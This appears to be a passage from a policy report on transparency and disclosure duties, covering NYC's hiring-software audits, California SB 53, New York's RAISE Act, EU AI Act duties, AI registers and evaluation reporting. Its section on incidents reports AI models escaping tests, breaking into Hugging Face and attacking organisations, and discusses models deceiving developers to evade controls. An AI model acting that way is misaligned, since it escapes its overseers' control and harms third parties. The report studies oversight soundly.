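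There is little evidence that this publicity makes sponsors report sooner. The tracker started in February 2018, and DeVito and colleagues, who built it, found no improvement in compliance between July 2018 and September 2019. But compliance might have worsened without the tracker, and a university that wants to avoid embarrassment may need more than a year to find and post its old results.

A tracker can also detect only violations of the rules as its builders have coded them. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) counted 1,468 trials without results in October 2020, and the tracker classed only four of them as breaking American law. That number was probably too low, because a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the duty to report results also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, which the tracker did not yet include. Most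 of the other trials fell short of the World Health Organization's standards, which are unenforceable.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 created a disclosure duty, but outsiders cannot work out its scope. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants or choose whom to promote have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

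The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by that of the most successful group:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure. But publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

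The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their own decisions. US federal agencies have similar discretion over which of their systems count as high-impact.

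In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured what job seekers could find a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, as if applying for a job. The searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had published an audit.

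The other 95% may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the definition, sent their notices by email, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York because of the law.

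The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In related interviews, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that continues all year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a company with a bad audit not to publish it. Readers cannot assume that a company without a published audit is hiding a bad one, since most such companies may have nothing to disclose.

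Even a published ratio can mislead, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 40 people who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.64. This is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could put many of the tools below 0.8. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly removes Indigenous applicants.

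By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, after hundreds of hours of searching. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an audit, although nearly all of these companies use software to manage applications. New York City keeps no central collection of the audits, and some employers erased earlier audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

### Who checks the employers

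The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors found enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

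Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, even when people can get through by phone. An applicant who received no notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, including problems with the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the department's review could not have found an employer that published nothing.

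Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the city no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the city had this power but rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of published audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about, so it is unlikely to detect widespread non-compliance if it exists.

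The department has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the city asks about them.

Even with more inspectors, the city would still have to argue with each employer that discloses nothing about whether the law covers its tool. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and that employers file their audits in one place and in one format. The city could also require a nil return, as British departments had to submit. Each employer without an audit would have to declare in writing that it uses no such tool, or explain why its tool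 is exempt, and inspectors could then check that statement.

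## Laws that require frontier developers to report

Frontier developers used to publish safety frameworks and model reports only because they had promised to. California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of those promises into legal duties. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

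The California Legislature found in *SB 53* (2025) that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law falls short of this because it contains no form for companies to fill in, and each company still chooses its own tests and decides how much risk is too much.

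### Who has to report

SB 53 applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later training. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies to the company.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. But the Act's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one risks little by ignoring these duties.

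Outsiders can usually find out a company's revenue, but not how much computing power it used. In Stanford's transparency index, the developers that probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

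The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. The EU applies its strictest duties at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Models above 10²⁵ operations |
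| Public | Safety framework; model report at release | Same, plus a state list of developers | Summary of training data; sometimes a shortened framework and model report |
| Authority only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Full framework and model report; technical documentation; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may die or be badly hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone may die or be badly hurt | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
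| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European entries on frameworks, model reports and incident deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

### One release under SB 53

Under SB 53, a company with revenue of $2 billion a year must have a safety framework on its website before it releases a frontier model. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company chooses its own thresholds, but it must comply with the framework it writes. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It does not have to mark what changed, so readers could still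 miss changes like those Zhu found in the voluntary frameworks.

The company must publish a model report by the day it releases the model, but does not need anyone's approval for the release. The report can be part of an ordinary system card, and has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the release, which would now break the law if the model was above the threshold.

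SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A model report can therefore comply with the law without covering bias, privacy or everyday errors.

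If the company's engineers had already been using the model for six months, the company would not have had to publish a report during that time, because that requirement begins when it makes the model available to outsiders. It would instead have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. Much of what SB 53 requires companies to report about internal use, the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic, will therefore probably reach only officials.

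Suppose a company's model breaks out of a test, hacks another business and causes $40 million of damage without hurting anyone. The company probably would not have to report this. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The hack would count if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, but not if this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

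The company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to send that version to the state.

It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. The ban on misleading statements is stricter than the rule for Grossman's apple seller, who could be as vague as he liked. But SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company with some evidence for an optimistic summary could defend it.

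Only California's attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.05% of this company's $2 billion revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $60 million. SB 53 gives officials no general power to inspect the company or test its models, so they may depend on its staff to learn that a report is false. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general.

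### What New York adds

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the law close to SB 53. Among the remaining differences, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules that require further reporting. The state could therefore introduce a common form without passing another law.

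Large developers must file a statement with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company and its main owners. The company must renew it every two years or pay $1,000 for each day it is late. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list will be a very small register with little technical information, but readers will be able to notice if a company is missing. New York City's law on hiring software has no such list.

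### Europe's duties and the code of practice

Under the AI Act, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

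The Act describes these duties in general terms. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a more detailed way to show compliance. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish shortened versions only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

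The EU therefore gives its regulator more information than California does, since European officials can read the full model report and demand more, but it guarantees the public less, possibly only a summary. The code's incident rules are also broader than California's. They set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the $40 million hack might have to be reported in Europe, though probably not in California.

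### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It accused OpenAI of at least three violations of the law.

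OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and said that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The system card did include substantive results from the Preparedness assessment, in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability. But the Midas Project says that the older framework does not assess loss of control, and two months before the Astra release OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test.

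If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally, SB 53 required it to summarise the results in its model reports, and if it did not, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness results are an adequate substitute, which is plausible for hacking but harder to accept for a category the Preparedness Framework does not assess. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over this or any other alleged breach of SB 53.

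Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under the law, "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." So OpenAI could have avoided the accusation by promising less. But the accusation was possible only because the law required the company to publish definite rules and follow them. Before 2026, an outsider who found the same gap could have embarrassed the company but would have had no legal duty to cite.

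Anthropic has both a compliance framework, published for SB 53 in December 2025, and an older voluntary policy. If only the compliance framework is binding, a company can keep its legal promises brief and put the detailed ones in a voluntary policy, which it can change without giving a justification. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that both documents count as frameworks.

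### The hacks that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Nobody seems to have been physically hurt, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI case, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

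OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The public learned about both sets of incidents because the companies voluntarily disclosed them, so voluntary disclosure worked better here than the legal duty. But a company that had kept quiet would probably not have broken California's reporting rule.

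In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In their account, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The statute relies more on trusting companies than on checking them. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but has no stated power to investigate an incident that a company decided not to report.

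From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report of combined, anonymised information about incidents. If only one or two companies report incidents, the office may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying them. A count of zero would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the year was safe or that the definition of an incident excluded everything that went wrong.

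### The Commission's first requests

The EU acted on the same incidents within months of gaining its powers. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

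On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is uncertain whether the Act applies to the two incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that both incidents are exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. The Act's wording supports the lawyers' reading more clearly, but that reading would leave the EU unable to act on a dangerous model until the developer tried to sell it.

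Whatever the Commission decides, the requests already show one advantage of a regulator with legal powers. When a model report is inadequate, the AI Office can demand the missing information and fine a company that gives a false answer, whereas an ordinary reader can only complain or distrust the company.

### Training data and the thinnest duty

California's AB 2013 has also applied since 1 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to describe their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how this requirement became weaker as the bill passed through the legislature. After companies objected, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give general ranges instead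 of exact sizes.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted summaries. Google used one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and said its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

OpenAI's summary closely matches the answer that scored zero in Stanford's 2025 transparency index, a voluntary survey, because it was too vague. The main addition is one sentence saying that OpenAI also uses synthetic data, so the law obtained little more on this question than the survey had.

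Shen and colleagues argue that policies like AB 2013 rest on three fallacies: that the information lawmakers require will serve their purpose, that companies will provide it accurately, and that behaviour will then change.

Shen and colleagues call the problem with the first assumption the specification gap. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs to be able to enter the title and get a yes or no, and they found no law that requires developers to offer this. A statement that the data includes copyrighted works does not answer her question. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample of the data, and a list of sources is not enough.

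The enforcement gap is easier to see in food labelling, which inspired many AI proposals. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Enforcement of AB 2013 is weaker still. The law names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty under California's unfair competition law is at most $2,500 per violation. A vague summary is cheaper for a developer than full disclosure, which may help copyright owners to sue. American courts can award them up to $150,000 for each deliberately copied work.

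The impact gap remains even if the disclosures are useful and true. Few consumers will understand a long account of training data, and consumers may have no alternative if every good model uses similar material. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted works is similarly unhelpful, since almost any developer could write the same thing.

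The first filings fit this argument well, but Shen and colleagues wrote within weeks of the law taking effect and did not measure its results. Other evidence suggests that they overstate some of the gaps. IBM's answer to the transparency index was also only a description, but it listed every method, so readers could rule out any method not on the list. The specification gap therefore depends partly on how the law is written. Even without access to the data, readers would learn more from a law that required a complete list than from one that required a high-level summary.

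The three largest developers also filed promptly, although nobody was likely to fine them. Weak enforcement seems to have affected what they filed more than whether they filed. Disclosure can work even when consumers don't act on it, as it did when managers of industrial sites compared their emissions with those of similar sites. Competitors might benefit most from AB 2013, as xAI complains, but a competitor that studies a developer's data sources is more likely to copy its methods than to treat authors better.

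The EU requires a more informative summary of training data than California does. Every company must answer the same questions, using a template the Commission published in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text and images. A newspaper can search that list for its own site, which is not possible with any of the Californian summaries, but the novelist still cannot search for her book. Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, was released with a completed summary in September 2025. Its developers risked little by providing one because they had already published how they built their dataset. Companies have until August 2027 to file summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, and it is unclear how many of the largest developers have filed them for newer models.

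### Where federal law stands

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or model reports. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. Congress could override them, and under its own terms SB 53 will not apply where federal law does so.

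Some developers want a federal law. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would override some state laws. After safety advocates criticised the bill, Anthropic said the override provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Depending on its wording, a federal law could replace the reports that states require with better ones or abolish them.

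The federal government has sought access to models for itself. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let officials examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Officials may learn a great deal from this access, but very little about it is public. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

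## Which fields inform oversight

Lawmakers can make an organisation fill in a field, but the answer will be of little use if they chose the wrong question.

### A test for a field

An answer is evidence that a system is well managed only if a reader is more likely to see it for a well-managed system than for a badly managed one. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = chance of the answer if the system is well managed ÷ chance of the answer if it is badly managed.

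A reader turns her prior belief into odds and multiplies them by this ratio. Suppose an auditor thinks that 60% of welfare tools are well managed, which gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. She then reads in a tool's record that "a human reviews the output". If every agency writes this, the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, so her odds stay at 1.5 and she has learned nothing about whether the tool is well managed.

Suppose the schema has a field for the tool's error rate in each group of claimants. An agency can fill it only if someone has measured the errors. Suppose also that agencies have these figures for 80% of well-managed tools and 20% of badly managed ones. A record with figures then has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 6 and the auditor's belief that the tool is well managed from 60% to 86%. A blank has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, which lowers her belief to 27%. Both results help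 her decide where to send inspectors.

This assumes that nobody invents the figures. If agencies made them up for half of the badly managed tools that had none, 60% of badly managed tools would have figures. The ratio would fall from 4 to 1.33, and a record with figures would raise her belief only to 67%. Spot checks make inventing figures riskier, so a field is more informative when someone can verify the answer.

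Better wording can also make a weak field more informative. A schema could require agencies to report how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the tool, instead of just whether a human reviews the output. If staff approve everything within seconds, a truthful answer about review time would reveal it. The overrule rate is harder to interpret because a low rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that reviewers are not paying attention, so readers also need the error rate.

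Some fields are worth including even with a ratio of 1. Instructions for appealing, for example, reveal little about a tool's accuracy, but a claimant can act on them.

### What registers ask for

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records covering 72 countries. It groups the registers' columns into 23 comparable fields and notes which registers have each one.

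The text lists 17 registers but reports comparing 120 pairs. Sixteen registers make 120 pairs (16 × 15 / 2), while 17 would make 136, so the comparison must have covered 16. That fits the method, in which Das and Guha found 17 national sources, excluded three and added two international collections, leaving 16.

| Field | Registers that have it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| System name | 16 |
| Responsible organisation | 16 |
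| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage, such as pilot or in use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 |
| Legal basis | 2 |
| External evaluation | 2 |
| Appeals | 1 |

Any agency can fill in the common fields, however badly it runs its system. The rarer fields are more likely to show whether an agency manages its system well, or to help someone challenge a decision. Only the United States has a field for appeals. The Netherlands and the United States have one for risks, and France and the United States have one for external evaluation.

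These counts are probably a little low. The British template covers both risks and appeals, but Das and Guha count Britain as having neither, perhaps because they used the data that registers publish rather than the forms officials complete. Even with Britain added, only three registers would have a field for risks and only two would have one for appeals.

Average completion ranged from 54.9% in the United States to 100% in Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore. But the American schema had 21 of the 23 fields, compared with eight in Singapore and five in Argentina. The average American record therefore held 11 or 12 answers, more than twice as many as an Argentine one.

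Broad schemas have more gaps partly because their extra fields take more work. An official already knows a system's name and owner, but can't report an evaluation until someone has done one. Some of the American gaps may also be legitimate, since the nine risk fields are required for only about 6% of the inventory.

Governments do not seem to be converging on a common schema. Das and Guha scored each pair of registers by the fields they shared, from 0 for none to 1 for an identical set. Registers that started within two years of each other averaged 0.54 and other pairs averaged 0.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

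### Blanks in Germany and gaps in Canada

Germany has no national register, but two platforms partly serve the same purpose. Peljto and colleagues audited both against a checklist they drew from a 2025 proposal for a national register.

The federal administration's platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), listed 115 active systems in May 2026. It has fields for data protection impact assessments, but agencies left them blank for every system the auditors analysed, and none gave a reason. A field that is always blank has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does a field that every agency answers the same way. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists 1,305 projects, mainly from research and industry, and has no fields for impact assessments, so readers learn as little about them there as on the federal platform.

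The federal platform helps agencies find and reuse each other's software, and the other promotes German research and innovation, so public scrutiny is not the main purpose of either. The auditors also found no systems from the federal police or the Federal Criminal Police Office, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

Canada's register has a different weakness, which is missing or vague information about data. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 records in the trial version and found that 24.4% did not specify what data the system used. Many others gave answers such as "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint", which count as completed fields but are useless to a privacy regulator. By contrast, the record for a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods shows that it draws on 28 banks of personal information,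 more than any other system in the register. That gives a regulator a good reason to examine this tool first.

The records rarely mentioned how agencies train staff to use a system, how staff should treat uncertain results, or how free they are to disagree with the system. These gaps come mostly from how the records are designed, because the main fields cover a system's users, supplier, data, abilities and status. Agencies often filled the results field with aims such as "reducing workload" and "managing backlogs", which they could write even if the tool were useless. Processing times before and after the tool's introduction would show whether it had saved any work.

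The missing information matters less for some systems than for others. About 86% of the systems are for internal use, and some of these, such as a program that summarises meetings, don't need an appeal process. Das and colleagues studied only the records, so an agency that left staff training out of the register may still train its staff well.

### Seven fields for frontier models

Frontier developers have good reason to withhold more, since details of a dangerous test can help an attacker. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for an international network of government evaluators, distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material, and the developer needs the full details of any weakness. The last column of this table applies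 the same principle.

| Field | Decision it serves | How to check it | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method and threshold | Whether the result justifies release | Compare it with a plan filed before the test; repeat part of the test | Public, except for hazardous questions |
| Results with and without safeguards | How strong the safeguards must be | Let an outside evaluator test both versions | Scores public; ways around the safeguards confidential |
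| Who tested, and with what access | How much to trust the result | Ask the tester | Public |
| Internal deployment | Whether to restrict the company's own use | Inspect logs and interview staff | Summary public; details for the regulator |
| Incidents | Whether to investigate or warn others | Compare with logs and accounts from staff and victims | Regulator immediately; public once it is safe |
| Changes since the last version | Whether earlier tests still apply | Compare the documents; test both versions | Public |
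| Compute and data | Which legal duties apply; whether test scores are reliable | Inspect computing records; search the data | Ranges and main sources public; exact figures and samples confidential |

### Methods, safeguards and testers

Companies often publish a test score without enough information to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They include reporting the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards in place during the test, the uncertainty in the score, and how human experts performed. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a full report on a poor test can score well.

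STREAM's criterion on thresholds is one of the most useful. In one of its examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that the model cannot give expert laboratory advice. The developer reasons that novices score 60% and that the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would lead to more testing. Registering the threshold, like registering a clinical trial's main outcome, prevents the developer from changing it after seeing the result. STREAM also asks companies to state what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion.

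*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM. Of 23 criteria, eight were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what would have changed the conclusion. The reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time.

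The o3 report shows how much the method can matter. OpenAI used a virology test in a format where the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that the new model was no better at solving problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. This does not look like concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and published its report before SecureBio made the recommendation.

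Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Google models, so readers could not tell from it how the model performed against human experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, they found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three.

To decide how strong a model's safeguards must be, a regulator needs test scores both with and without them. Testing without safeguards estimates what a criminal could do after getting around them, while testing with them shows how much protection they give. If a company publishes only the score with safeguards, a low score may mean that the model lacks knowledge of weapons or merely that it refuses to answer. A model that refuses could become dangerous once someone finds a way to make it comply.

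It matters who ran a test because outsiders seldom repeat a company's tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. Of 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Testers may have given the model different instructions or more time, so a difference does not prove that anyone cheated.

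Readers usually cannot find out why the scores differ. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For the 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outsiders' records contained 16.6%. Some companies may have published the settings in places that the collection did not cover, but readers would still have to search for them.

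ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Evaluators should state what access they had and who could edit their findings, too. Without that disclosure, readers would not have known that Anthropic had the right to veto one of METR's reviews.

### Ten trials or three hundred

"No dangerous successes" is a common kind of reassurance, but its value depends on the number of trials. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in a share p of attempts. The chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A standard way to find the highest plausible rate is to set this chance to 5%:

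(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model gives no dangerous help in 10 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous help is about 26%, so a model that gave such help in a quarter of attempts could pass the test by luck. With no dangerous help in 300 trials, the bound falls to about 1%.

Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a safe model succeeds at the dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts and an unsafe one succeeds once in 50. The chance of no successes in 10 trials is 99% for the safe model and 82% for the unsafe one, a ratio of 1.2. A regulator who was 50% confident that the model was safe would become only 55% confident after seeing this result. The chance of no successes in 300 trials is 74% for the safe model and 0.23% for the unsafe one, a ratio of about 320, which would raise the regulator's confidence from 50% to above 99%.

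Even 300 clean trials may not be enough. At a success rate of 1%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what an attacker would try. If the testers used only simple requests, the result is weak evidence of how a skilled attacker would fare, so STREAM asks companies to describe how they tried to get around the safeguards.

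Uncertainty matters for ordinary scores too. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, a buyer has little reason to think it is better.

### Use inside the company

Developers use their most capable models themselves before anyone outside can test them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper proposes a single format for the reports on internal risk that California, New York and the European code of practice each require. The format includes signs that an employee might misuse a model, which the paper proposes sharing mainly with regulators, in confidence.

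Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list possible disclosures about models that do sensitive work such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's systems. They include models that the public can also use, because the risk comes from the work and from the access it requires. They would give priority to four subjects:

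- the worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

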